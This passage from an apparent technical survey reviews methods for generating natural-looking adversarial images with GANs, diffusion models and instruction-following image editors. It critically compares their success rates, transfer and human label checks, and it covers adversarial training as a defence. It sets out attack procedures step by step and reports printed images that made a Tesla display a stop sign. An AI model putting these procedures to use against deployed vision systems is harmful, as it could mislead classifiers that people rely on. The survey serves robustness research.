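All three classifiers have the same average distance, although only the second is always right. For the 3 alone, the third classifier has the largest distance because it still labels the image "3" after the digit has become an 8. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every image "3" has an infinite latent distance and about 10% accuracy on MNIST. In practice, less accurate classifiers probably have smaller distances because their boundaries are irregular and come close to images on both sides.

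One of the published sentence examples shows the problem. The first sentence says that a man walks among large trees, and the second that he is lost in the woods, which may or may not be true. The attack changed the second sentence to "The man is lost in a bed", and the TreeLSTM changed its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", which looks like the right answer for the new sentence. Some of the outdoor photographs have a similar problem, since one way the attack changed the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" was by replacing a tree with a tower.

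Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large latent changes can alter the class, but argue that the distance still ranks classifiers correctly because those needing such large changes are better. Their results on 80 networks support using the distance to compare accuracy. In their human study, they asked people whether digits looked handwritten and which was closer to the original. They didn't ask which digit people saw, so the study doesn't establish how many of the examples were real mistakes.

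In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) tested what latent distance measures. They trained five classifiers for each of three tasks: recognising digits, classifying faces by gender, and telling bedrooms from churches. They also trained a separate generator for each class, which makes a search starting from a church less likely to end at a bedroom. Latent distance rose with accuracy on clean images but not with resistance to ordinary pixel attacks.

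A more accurate classifier can be easier to fool with a standard attack. On images of bedrooms and churches, training with visible random noise made the average pixel change needed to fool the classifier about five times as large, but accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.5%. A tester who relied on latent distance would tend to prefer the classifier that was easier to fool with PGD. This fits the view that errors on the data manifold are ordinary generalisation errors. Latent distance can help estimate accuracy when labels are scarce, but it can't replace a standard attack.

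Buzhinsky and colleagues also ran PGD on the latent code, using the classifier's gradient, and found changes that looked smaller than those Zhao and colleagues had reported. Random search is inefficient even when the code has only 64 numbers. If the classifier's score is linear in the code, the best of 5,000 random directions is a little less than half as effective as the gradient, so the search has to go about twice as far. Part of the unnaturalness people saw may therefore come from the search procedure rather than from LeNet's resistance.

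### Without a starting image

An attacker doesn't always need to begin with a particular picture. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, ask a generator for a new image of a chosen class, then adjust the code until the target classifier gets it wrong. (These are not the researchers behind the 2026 image-editing attack.) Their generator takes a class $y$ as well as a code $z$ and produces an image $x$. They use gradient descent on the code to minimise

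$$-\log f_t(x) + \lambda_1 D(z) - \lambda_2 \log c_y(x)$$

The first term is small when the target classifier gives a high probability, $f_t$, to the wrong class $t$. In the second term, $D(z)$ measures how far the code moves beyond a small allowed distance from a random starting code. This penalty keeps the searches from all ending at the same image. The third term is small when another classifier, trained alongside the generator, gives a high probability, $c_y$, to the intended class. But this doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise the image, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out. For the MNIST experiments, Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero, which removed the third term.

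They had five paid workers check the label of each image. Each worker chose a class, or "N/A" if the image showed none, and the majority choice became the label. On ordinary MNIST digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

The attack's main target was a digit classifier proven to withstand any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 94.2% of test digits. For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images that the classifier misclassified, and the workers confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of the images. The proof covers only small changes to existing images, so these results don't contradict it.

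For the digit 1, workers confirmed only 57.3% of the images, well below the average. A 1 has few strokes to vary, so it may be hard to make one that fools a good classifier and still looks like a 1.

PGD reached a similar success rate of 83.5% when its budget was doubled to 0.2. When people saw an attacked digit next to a real one, they picked out PGD's images 87.6% of the time and the generated ones 78.2% of the time. If the images had been perfectly realistic, people would have been guessing and scored 50%. The generated digits were harder to spot than PGD's but still far from convincing.

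They also transferred less well than one might expect of natural examples. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the confirmed images that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. An ordinary ResNet classified 92.7% of them correctly.

### Editing glasses, age and hair

A latent code usually has no obvious meaning, so the attacker can't predict how changing it will alter the image. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) instead uses generative models with named controls. The attack starts from a photograph of a face and follows the gradient of a classifier that labels faces as male or female to adjust attributes such as glasses, age, hair colour or nose shape.

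On 500 photographs, changing only the glasses reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52%, and changing only the nose shape reduced it to 14%. The strongest attack changed age, chubbiness and skin tone together and reduced accuracy to 1%. Choosing the worst of ten random settings of the same three attributes reduced it only to 81%, so most of the drop came from following the gradient. Adding controls usually made the attack stronger, as we would expect from the linear model, since the attacker has more ways to change the score.

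Joshi and colleagues don't report having people check that the edited faces kept their original label. They relied on the generative model to leave the rest of the face alone and limited how far each control could move. These safeguards are weak, especially because the controls weren't fully independent. Changing someone's apparent age or face shape may also change whether people see a man or a woman, in which case the classifier's new answer is not clearly a mistake.

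They also report that their attack beat PGD, which left the classifier with 26.2% accuracy. But PGD could change each pixel value by up to 1.74, or 87% of the full range from −1 to 1. An attack with that much freedom should reduce accuracy almost to zero, as Carlini and Wagner's attack did in the same comparison. PGD's result therefore suggests poor settings and is weak evidence about whether editing faces is a stronger attack.

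Many edited faces with obvious flaws didn't fool the classifier, and the researchers wondered whether requiring an image to look natural is itself a strong defence. The requirement rules out most of the changes available to an attacker using PGD.

### Retraining the generator

The attacks described so far leave the generator unchanged and search for a new code each time. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, instead change the generator's weights so that almost any code gives an image that fools the target. After some initial training, each new example needs only one pass through the generator. They estimate that generating examples this way is 400 to 2,000 times as fast as Song and colleagues' search.

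The generator has to learn to make images that are realistic and that the classifier gets wrong. When Dunn and colleagues trained a digit generator from scratch for both goals, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that helped one goal hurt the other. The conflict was much milder when they began with a generator that already made good images. They also trained it to fool the classifier in only a tenth of the steps and used the rest to maintain realism.

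This approach was efficient enough for ImageNet. A pretrained BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, needed no more than 40 further training steps to fool ResNet-152 more than 99% of the time, compared with about 100,000 steps to train BigGAN from scratch.

But that 99% is only how often ResNet-152 disagreed with the class requested from BigGAN. Dunn and colleagues had people check labels only for MNIST, where 80% of the images that fooled a provably robust classifier showed the intended digit. On ImageNet, when they aimed for a particular wrong class, the Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12. This measure of image quality is higher when the images are varied and a standard classifier recognises them with confidence. Some of the fall could be because the images fooled the scoring classifier too, but it is still a reason to doubt that they showed the requested class. The 99%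 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the true success rate.

In the digit experiments, stronger targets again led to worse examples. 90% of the images made to fool an ordinary network kept their intended label, compared with 80% for the robust one. People also had to find the generated digit among ten images. They missed it 60% of the time when it was made to fool the ordinary network and 50% of the time when it was made to fool the robust one. Random guessing would miss it 90% of the time.

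### Mistakes by the generator

A simple calculation shows why good classifiers make this kind of testing difficult. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class with probability $g$ and the classifier misreads a correctly drawn image with probability $c$. If both are small, the share of disagreements that are real classifier errors is about

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

Dunn and colleagues measured this share for a generator they had not retrained. Among the digits that the robust classifier seemed to get wrong, 66% showed the intended digit. About a third were therefore the generator's errors, so $c$ was roughly twice $g$. If a better classifier made half as many errors with the same generator, only half of the disagreements would be real classifier errors. Halving the classifier's errors again would reduce that share to a third.

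An attack faces the same difficulty, even though it doesn't sample at random. It searches for any image that the classifier labels differently from the requested class, so it can succeed by finding a badly drawn image as well as a real mistake. The generator therefore has to improve along with the classifier. Zhao and colleagues had already found GANs fragile to train, and they had to balance the sizes of the generator, the inverter and the network that judged the images. Diffusion models later offered another way to make realistic images.

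Software can filter out some of the bad images, but it isn't a reliable check on labels. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five tools for generating test images, two of them based on generative models, using 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid and matched the assessors' judgments 78% of the time. But an image counts as valid if it clearly shows any class, so a 5 that has turned into a perfect 3 passes, even though a classifier that labels it "3" is right.

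For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used only human judgements of labels when it compared GANs, diffusion models and an older kind of generator. With two people checking each image, the comparison needed 364 participants. Images are easy to generate, but identifying the adversarial ones can still take as much human work as sorting photographs.

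## Can diffusion models produce natural adversarial examples?

A search through a GAN can succeed by finding a poorly generated image instead of a real classifier mistake, and this becomes a bigger problem as classifiers improve. Diffusion models generate more convincing images than GANs. They also build each image in many small steps, so an attacker can intervene at every step instead of only choosing a starting code.

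### Steering the noise removal

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real images and have a network predict the noise. At noise level $t$, the noisy version of an image $x_0$ is

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \beta_t\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise. As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero and the noise takes over. If the network predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the original image:

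$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \beta_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\alpha_t}$$

Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.6, $\beta_t$ is 0.8, and a pixel value of 0.5 receives noise of 1. The noisy value is 1.1. A perfect prediction of the noise recovers 0.5, but a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.63. The formula multiplies any error in the prediction by $\beta_t/\alpha_t$, so the estimate is poor while the image is still mostly noise. To make a new image, the model therefore starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, making a new prediction at each step, often for hundreds of steps.

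The network can also take a class or a written prompt $y$. The effect of the prompt is the difference between the two predictions:

$$v_y = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Multiplying this difference by a number well above 1 makes the image match the prompt more closely.

A classifier can also guide the image towards a class. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes a noisy image more typical of class $y$ is the sum of two gradients:

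$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

Classifier guidance combines two gradients. The first, computed from the predicted noise, makes the image more realistic. The second comes from the classifier. An attacker keeps $y$ in the prompt but uses the victim classifier's gradient for a different class, $\tilde y$. For example, the prompt might be "tiger" while the gradient pushes the image towards "toilet paper". AdvDiff (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2024) works this way.

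*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) ran a small PGD attack on the partly denoised image after each denoising step. It kept each change smaller than the model's noise level at that step, so that later steps would remove the conspicuous parts. On ImageNet, it used 400 denoising steps with up to 25 PGD steps in each, or up to 10,000 gradient computations per image. The attack can also start from a photograph, in which case it uses Grad-CAM to find the main object and changes that area less than the rest.

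Chen and colleagues compared AdvDiffuser with the GAN search of Song, Kushman and colleagues on an adversarially trained classifier that labels faces as male or female. AdvDiffuser succeeded 99.1% of the time and took 12.8 seconds per image, while the GAN search succeeded 91.1% of the time and took 23.6 seconds.

DiffAttack alters an existing photograph. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), it first runs the diffusion process backwards to find a latent code that reproduces the photograph. It then computes the classifier's gradient through the denoising steps and uses it to adjust the code. One extra loss term disrupts the links between the prompt's words and regions of the picture, and another preserves the picture's structure.

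### A small perturbation in a generated image

Steering a diffusion model with the victim classifier's gradient often produces an ordinary picture of a tiger with an invisible pattern on it. The diffusion model pulls the image towards realistic tigers, while the gradient pulls it towards anything the classifier labels "toilet paper". If the classifier has had no adversarial training, almost every picture of a tiger is a tiny distance from an image it labels "toilet paper", so the easiest way to satisfy both pulls is to add a small perturbation to a normal tiger.

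Collins and colleagues propose this explanation and support it by generating the same picture with and without steering. The difference between the two versions was small enough to count as a standard perturbation. Normal classifier guidance avoids the problem because its classifier is trained on noisy images. This makes the classifier more robust, so its gradient points towards visible features of the class.

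Their version of plain steering may also have encouraged hidden patterns, because it used the victim's gradient only during the last 200 of 1,000 noise levels. By then, a picture's layout is largely settled and mostly fine detail can still change.

### Steering towards two classes

NatADiff, the method that Collins and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, is designed to add visible features of the wrong class to the picture. It is based on the idea that many natural errors come from shortcuts. For example, a classifier that associates snowbanks with snowplows may mistake a school bus beside a snowbank for a snowplow, even if the picture contains no hidden pattern.

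The attack uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from written prompts. At each step it does the following:

1. It predicts the noise with no prompt, with the true class as the prompt, and with both classes, as in "toilet paper and tiger".
2. It combines the three predictions into a direction that leads mostly towards the true class and partly towards the overlap of the two.
3. It estimates the finished image, makes several transformed copies of it, such as crops and rotations, and averages the classifier's logits over them.
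4. It computes the gradient of the target class's probability, scales it to a length of 1, and adjusts the predicted noise to follow it.

If $v_y$ is the effect of the true class and $v_{y \cap \tilde y}$ the effect of the combined prompt, the adjusted prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{y \cap \tilde y} - s\,\beta_t\, g$$

Here $g$ is the scaled gradient and $s$ is the steering strength. In the main experiments, $\omega$ and $\rho$ were both 7.5 and $\mu$ was 0.2, so the true class had a weight of 6 and the overlap a weight of 1.5.

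Estimating the finished image matters because the victim classifier was not trained on noisy ones. Averaging over transformations, as in the transfer attack DIM, weakens hidden patterns, while a visible feature such as a roll of paper remains recognizable after a crop or a small rotation.

This steering can push the picture off the data manifold. NatADiff therefore adds noise back and denoises again between noise levels 800 and 500, five times in all, which gives the diffusion model more chances to repair the picture. If the finished image doesn't fool the surrogate, the attack starts again with stronger steering, for up to five attempts in total.

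The attacker can choose the wrong class at random or choose one similar to the true class. The second option, called similarity targeting, uses CLIP's text encoder to turn every class name into a list of numbers, then selects the wrong class whose list is closest to the true class's.

### What NatADiff achieved

Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images in each run and tested them on nine ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified when ResNet-50 was the surrogate. "Plain steering" is their implementation of AdvDiff's method, and ACA is another diffusion attack that alters the content of a photograph. The average covers eight networks, including the largest, ViT-H, a vision transformer with roughly 630 million parameters.

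| Attack | ResNet-50 | Average of the other eight | ViT-H | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 5.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% | – |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | 10.5% | 0.3 |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 0.7 |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 28.4% | 14.2 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% | 41.8% | 96.8 |
| Plain steering, random target | 99.6% | 31.4% | 25.8% | 13.5 |
| Plain steering, similar target | 99.9% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 13.5 |
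| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 51.8% | 36.8% | 103.1 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 64.3% | 45.3% | 103.1 |

With access to the weights of the largest network, ViT-H, the standard attacks PGD and AutoAttack succeeded 96.2% and 100% of the time. NatADiff reached 98.5% with random targets and 99.6% with similar ones, while ACA and DiffAttack reached only about 75%. A tester with full access to ViT-H therefore gains nothing in success rate from using a diffusion model. Each NatADiff image also takes over 300 times as long to generate as a PGD image, so generating ten thousand would take about 12 days on one graphics card.

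NatADiff's advantage is in transfer. PGD and AutoAttack images made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-H no more often than unaltered photographs did, while NatADiff's similar-target images fooled it 45.3% of the time. But PGD and AutoAttack aren't designed to transfer, and the comparison leaves out small-perturbation attacks designed to do so. One such attack, OPS, also used ResNet-50 as its surrogate and fooled a Swin transformer on 96.3% of images in tests by Wang and colleagues, compared with 65.2% for NatADiff in its own tests. OPS was allowed large perturbations of up to 16/255, and the test images differed. Still, NatADiff's results don't show that natural-looking examples transfer better than the best perturbations.

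### Errors that need no attack

The baseline in the table is also too low for NatADiff. It comes from real photographs, but NatADiff and plain steering generate new images, and classifiers make many more mistakes on generated images even without an attack. One reason is that the prompt is only a class name, so "crane" could produce a bird or a machine, which are separate ImageNet classes. The model may also draw the wrong breed of dog.

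The table has no row for unsteered generated images, but other results suggest an error rate of roughly 30%:

- Plain steering with random targets fooled the eight other networks 31.4% of the time on average. If its hidden patterns transfer as badly as PGD's, which added less than two points to the error on photographs, nearly all of these errors come from the images themselves.
- Cropping, rotating and removing the colour from the same images cut the error of ResNet-50, the network under attack, from 99.6% to 35.2%.
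- With very weak steering, ResNet-50 misclassified 38% of a sample of 50 NatADiff images, and the other networks misclassified between 26% and 38%.

Subtracting 31.4% leaves NatADiff with a gain of about 20 points for random targets and 33 for similar ones. On ViT-H, the same calculation gives gains of about 11 and 20 points. These estimates are rough but fairer than a comparison with the 5.7% error on real photographs.

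ACA raises a similar doubt, because the choice of surrogate made almost no difference to its results. Its images fooled the other eight networks 49.6% of the time when the surrogate was ResNet-50 and 50.3% when it was either Inception v3 or ViT-H. ACA may find weaknesses that all the networks share, or it may redraw the photographs so heavily that any network would often misclassify them. To tell these apart, researchers could run each attack with the classifier's gradient switched off and count the errors that remain.

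### Which parts of the method matter?

Collins and colleagues also removed parts of NatADiff to see what each contributed. The next table shows the results for random targets, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to ImageNet-A, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a network extracts from them. A lower FID means the generated images are more like the photographs in ImageNet-A.

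| Version | Average error of the other eight networks | Distance to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | 31.4% | 92.4 |
| NatADiff without transformations | 42.4% | 81.7 |
| NatADiff without overlap guidance | 46.7% | 78.9 |
| Full NatADiff (overlap weight 0.2) | 51.8% | 77.3 |
| NatADiff with overlap weight 0.5 | 65.9% | 80.1 |

Guidance towards the overlap, the method's main new idea, added only 5 points at the usual setting, while the transformations added 9. Much of the improvement over plain steering therefore comes from other changes, including starting the steering earlier and repeating the denoising.

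A larger overlap weight raises the success rate much further, but some of the added successes are not true adversarial examples. At high weights, some images show both objects, and others show only the target class, which makes the classifier's answer correct. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 because they saw neither problem in the images they inspected at that setting.

The choice between random and similar targets also involves a trade-off. Images with random targets were closer to ImageNet-A but of lower quality, with an Inception Score of 26.0. Images with similar targets scored 43.2, but their distance to ImageNet-A was 95.9, slightly more than the 94.7 for the ordinary photographs in the baseline. By this measure, the similar-target images, which transfer best from ResNet-50, are no closer to known natural errors than ordinary photographs are. Many of their errors may also be minor,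 since the class most similar to one dog breed is often another breed.

Random targets caused the most problems on ViT-H, where the images had an Inception Score of only 15.3 and contained visible flaws. Collins and colleagues say these flaws inflated the success rate. They suggest that ViT-H separates unrelated classes too well for the diffusion model to find a convincing image between them. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues also found that better classifiers led to less natural examples, in their case with small digit classifiers.

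The method also worked on Oxford Pets, a collection of cat and dog breeds. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and similar targets, NatADiff images fooled a vision transformer 35.7% of the time. PGD images did so 3.8% of the time, the same rate as real photographs, and plain steering with random targets reached 19.5%. These figures depend heavily on whether the diffusion model generated the right breed.

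### Did people agree with the labels?

Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 randomly selected NatADiff images made to fool ResNet-50 and asked whether each image contained the true class, the target class or neither. The participants chose the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%.

Label errors on this scale can't explain most of the transfer. Even if every image with a label error had also counted as a success, the average of 64.3% for similar targets would fall only to about 55%. But the study covered only 148 classes that the researchers considered easy to recognise, which exclude most of ImageNet's dog breeds. It also didn't cover the flawed images made against ViT-H. The question was whether a picture contained the true class, so a picture of a tiger next to a roll of toilet paper could count as correct even though "toilet paper" would also be a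 reasonable label.

FID can't replace human checks because it compares whole sets of images, and a set can score well even if many of its images show the wrong class. Collins and colleagues cite one earlier human check, for AdvDiff on handwritten digits, where 10% of the images had changed class. Digits are much easier to judge than a thousand kinds of object, so that figure is weak evidence about AdvDiff on ImageNet.

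### Steering with a reference photograph

In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) combine classifier guidance with a real photograph. After each of 1,000 denoising steps, they move the image slightly along the victim's gradient for the wrong class. They then copy in the important regions of the photograph, with a matching amount of noise. To find these regions, they cover different parts of the photograph and measure how the classifier's score changes. When the image is finished, they use the gradient to adjust the starting noise and repeat the process, for three rounds in total.

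The table gives the success rates of images made on ResNet-50. S²I-FGSM is a small-perturbation attack designed to transfer. Mixer-L, with roughly 200 million parameters, is the largest network in the comparison.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Mixer-L | Average of nine other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.4% | 13.3% | 33.9% | 23.8% |
| S²I-FGSM | 95.7% | 16.1% | 44.3% | 28.2% |
| DiffAttack | 87.0% | 35.9% | 55.3% | 45.6% |
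| AdvDiffuser | 91.4% | 37.5% | 53.8% | 45.6% |
| AdvDiff | 92.1% | 40.4% | 60.1% | 49.7% |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6% | 40.1% | 62.7% | 51.2% |

ScoreAdv transfers far better than S²I-FGSM but barely better than AdvDiff. With full access to ViT-B, it succeeded 88.7% of the time, slightly less than S²I-FGSM at 90.3%. The comparison doesn't include error rates on unattacked images, so part of the high error on Mixer-L may be ordinary mistakes. Huang and Tang describe their attack as aiming for a chosen wrong class, but the reported rates probably count any misclassification. A 40% transfer rate to ViT-B for a chosen class would be remarkable, since OPS reached 13% on a similar task.

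Are these images natural adversarial examples? Huang and Tang report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.8 decibels between the attacked images and the originals, which converts to a typical change per pixel value:

$$\frac{255}{10^{30.8/20}} \approx 7.4$$

The images therefore differ from the photographs by about 7 levels out of 255, almost as much as in a standard attack with a budget of 8/255. ScoreAdv's changes are smaller than PGD's in the paper's comparison, which come to about 16 levels by the same calculation, and they are harder to notice by the paper's automatic measures. But an image this close to its source seems more like a well-disguised perturbation than a new natural picture.

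### Prompts without a gradient

A diffusion model can produce images that mislead classifiers even without gradient guidance. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) looked for images in which a network detects an object that people don't see, the opposite of the mistakes above. They wrote prompts for stop signs that lacked the features people rely on, such as "blue stop sign", "square stop sign" or a stop sign with "hello" on it, and ran five object detectors on the resulting images.

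The next table compares how often the detectors and 82 people reported a stop sign in pictures from Deepfloyd IF, the diffusion model whose images fooled the detectors most.

| Picture | Detectors | People |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | – | 65% |
| Normal prompt | 98% | 56% |
| Wrong shape | 66% | 19% |
| Wrong colour | 88% | 11% |
| Wrong text | 88% | 7% |
| Added pattern | 82% | 25% |
| All four changes | 32% | 8% |

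Sato and colleagues emphasise the signs with the wrong text, which detectors recognised 88% of the time while 93% of people said there was no stop sign. But a third of the answers for real stop signs were also "no", so the participants may have applied a very strict standard or misunderstood the question. It is also hard to say what the right answer is for a red octagon that reads "hello". The pictures with all four changes are more convincing, because detectors still found a stop sign in about a third of them and hardly any people did. However, the people saw only pictures that had fooled at least one detector, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same images.

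The pictures also worked outside the laboratory. Sato and colleagues printed 11 of them on ordinary paper and held them in front of a Tesla Model 3, and the car's display showed a stop sign for 8. The researchers had not tailored the pictures to Tesla's system, but they had chosen ones that other detectors recognised with high confidence. The effect was less reliable at different distances.

The researchers suspect that diffusion models reproduce the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which are patterns that networks use and people don't notice. To test this, they trained one classifier in the normal way and another on images with most of the fragile features removed. When all four visible features were missing, the normal classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 78% and the other's from 93% to 61%, so the normal classifier seems to get extra help from something people can't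 see. But most of this difference came from DALL-E 2. For Deepfloyd IF, the model with the strongest effect on detectors, both classifiers still recognised more than 90% of the pictures.

### Searching through written edits

Image editors that follow written instructions let an attacker search through descriptions of a scene instead of latent codes. Song and colleagues built their 2026 attack on this idea. It needs only the victim's scores, and it may query the victim at most 100 times per photograph. Each round works as follows:

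1. A language model that can read images, Gemma 4, looks at the photograph and writes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the material or colour of surfaces.
2. The image editor FLUX.2 carries out each edit, and the victim classifies the results.
3. The attack scores each edit by the highest wrong class's score minus the true class's score. A positive number means that the victim is wrong.
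4. It combines the best edit with the others, one at a time, and keeps each combination that raises the score.
5. Gemma receives the scores and writes new edits, which are more specific versions of the winner and avoid what the losers had in common.

When an edit fools the victim, Gemma compares the new picture with the original. If it finds that the main object has changed or the scene looks implausible, it rejects the picture and the search continues.

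| Victim | Success rate | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 |
| Vision Mamba-Small | 90.9% | 11.2 |
| Swin-Base | 89.3% | 12.8 |
| DeiT-Base | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 |
| MambaVision-Base | 77.9% | 14.5 |

The four earlier black-box attacks lost much of their strength on newer networks and succeeded on at most 21% of images against MambaVision. The new attack weakens far less on these networks. It is also quick, at 26 seconds per image, and a successful search takes about a dozen queries, whereas the GAN search of Zhao and colleagues could take hundreds of thousands. MambaVision-Base was the hardest of the attacked networks to fool and, with about 98 million parameters, the largest whose size is stated. We can't tell from one network whether its size or its design made it harder to fool, and the experiment doesn't include any classifier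 as large as ViT-H.

Images made against Swin also fooled a ViT-Base network 51.9% of the time. DiffAttack, which could use Swin's gradient, reached 58.1%.

Song and colleagues then tested whether the written edits could be reused. They applied edits that had worked on one photograph of a class to 50 other photographs of the same class, for 21,500 images in total. With edits found on Swin, ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5% of the new images and Swin itself misclassified 36.7%. Such an attack would take unusually little computation, since a sentence that worked once could be reused without further search.

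But these rates include photographs that the network would have misclassified without an edit. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of unedited ImageNet photographs, so perhaps half of its errors here have nothing to do with the attack. The edits also worked better on ResNet-50 than on Swin, the network they were designed to fool, which suggests that they make pictures harder to classify in general rather than exploit a particular weakness of Swin.

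Without the guided search, the attack's edits caused an average error of 31.1% across eleven networks, compared with 43.4% for the full version. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which penalises the weaker search twice by counting all 50 photographs of a class as failures if a version found no working edit for that class.

The labels are again the main uncertainty. Gemma both writes the edits and judges the results, and Song and colleagues report no check by people. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the edits named another ImageNet class, and they didn't count it as a success when the victim predicted that class. But an edit can change the class without naming it. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes, so an instruction to make a red fox's fur grey could turn it into a grey fox. Gemma might accept the picture, because the animal is still a fox and the edit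 was supposed to change its colour. The prediction "grey fox" would then be correct, but it would still count as a successful attack.

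## Do defences stop natural adversarial examples?

Most defences against adversarial examples are designed for attacks that add a small pattern to an ordinary image. Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to the pattern, purification is meant to remove it, and detectors check for traces of it. A natural adversarial example contains no such pattern, so all three defences could fail against it.

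### What adversarial training covers

For every training image $x$ with class $y$, adversarial training aims for a classifier $f$ that satisfies

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The images $x+\delta$ form a small region around $x$, called a ball. A new photograph almost never falls inside one, because even moving the camera slightly changes some pixel values by far more than 8/255. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from new photographs, so the training objective does not cover them.

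Dunn and colleagues measured this distance for ten of their generated digits, chosen because they looked similar to the training set. Each differed from every training image by at least 0.838 at some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier they attacked had a proven guarantee only for changes of up to 0.1.

Distance alone doesn't cause errors, though. Most ordinary test digits also lie outside every ball, because two people's pen strokes rarely line up exactly, yet classifiers still get nearly all of them right. Adversarial training might therefore help with natural errors indirectly.

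A classifier can also be robust and wrong. For example, it might label a candle "jack-o'-lantern" and keep that answer for every change of up to 8/255.

### When adversarial training strengthens shortcuts

Adversarial training can even make some natural errors more likely. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied a linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding the results. Some of the features were core, meaning that they determine the right answer. Others were spurious, meaning that they only tend to accompany it, as grass often appears in photos of cows.

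If $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the prediction error, the average squared error under the worst attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the most that the attacker can shift the prediction, and how to compute it depends on how the budget limits the attack. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, as in most of the attacks so far, and the attacker's power is then the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line length of the whole change, and the attacker's power is then the length of the weight vector.

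For example, suppose there is one core feature and one background feature, and they always match in the training data. The models in the table make the same predictions on that data, but an attacker can shift some models' predictions further than others'.

| Background feature | Weight on core | Weight on background | Largest shift, ℓ2 attack | Largest shift, ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 | 0 | ε | ε |
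| Same scale as core | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71ε | ε |
| Three times the scale | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

Splitting the weight between the two features helps against an ℓ2 attack, because the attacker has to spread the budget over both. It doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attack, where the attacker can change every feature by the full amount. The background is then useful only if its values vary on a larger scale, so that the same budget disturbs it less. In practice a background is a less reliable cue than the object, so using it reduces accuracy somewhat, but that loss is more worthwhile when the budget is larger.

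Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in numerical tests with five features. Reliance on the spurious features rose with the budget under ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks it did so only when those features had the larger scale. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits backgrounds better than it fits colour or texture.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against each kind of attack, on pictures with swapped backgrounds. The ImageNet-9 test, which has nine broad classes, compares accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Waterbirds compares accuracy on birds against their usual background with accuracy on birds against the wrong one, such as a land bird over water. The table shows how many networks lost more accuracy when the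 background changed than the same ResNet did with ordinary training.

| Test | Trained against ℓ2 attacks | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the most extreme case on ImageNet-9, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on images with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the normally trained version. The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds is strong for ℓ2 training but almost evenly split for ℓ∞ training, which is more common in research on standard attacks. In a few tests on a wider ResNet, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce this reliance, which the theory doesn't explain.

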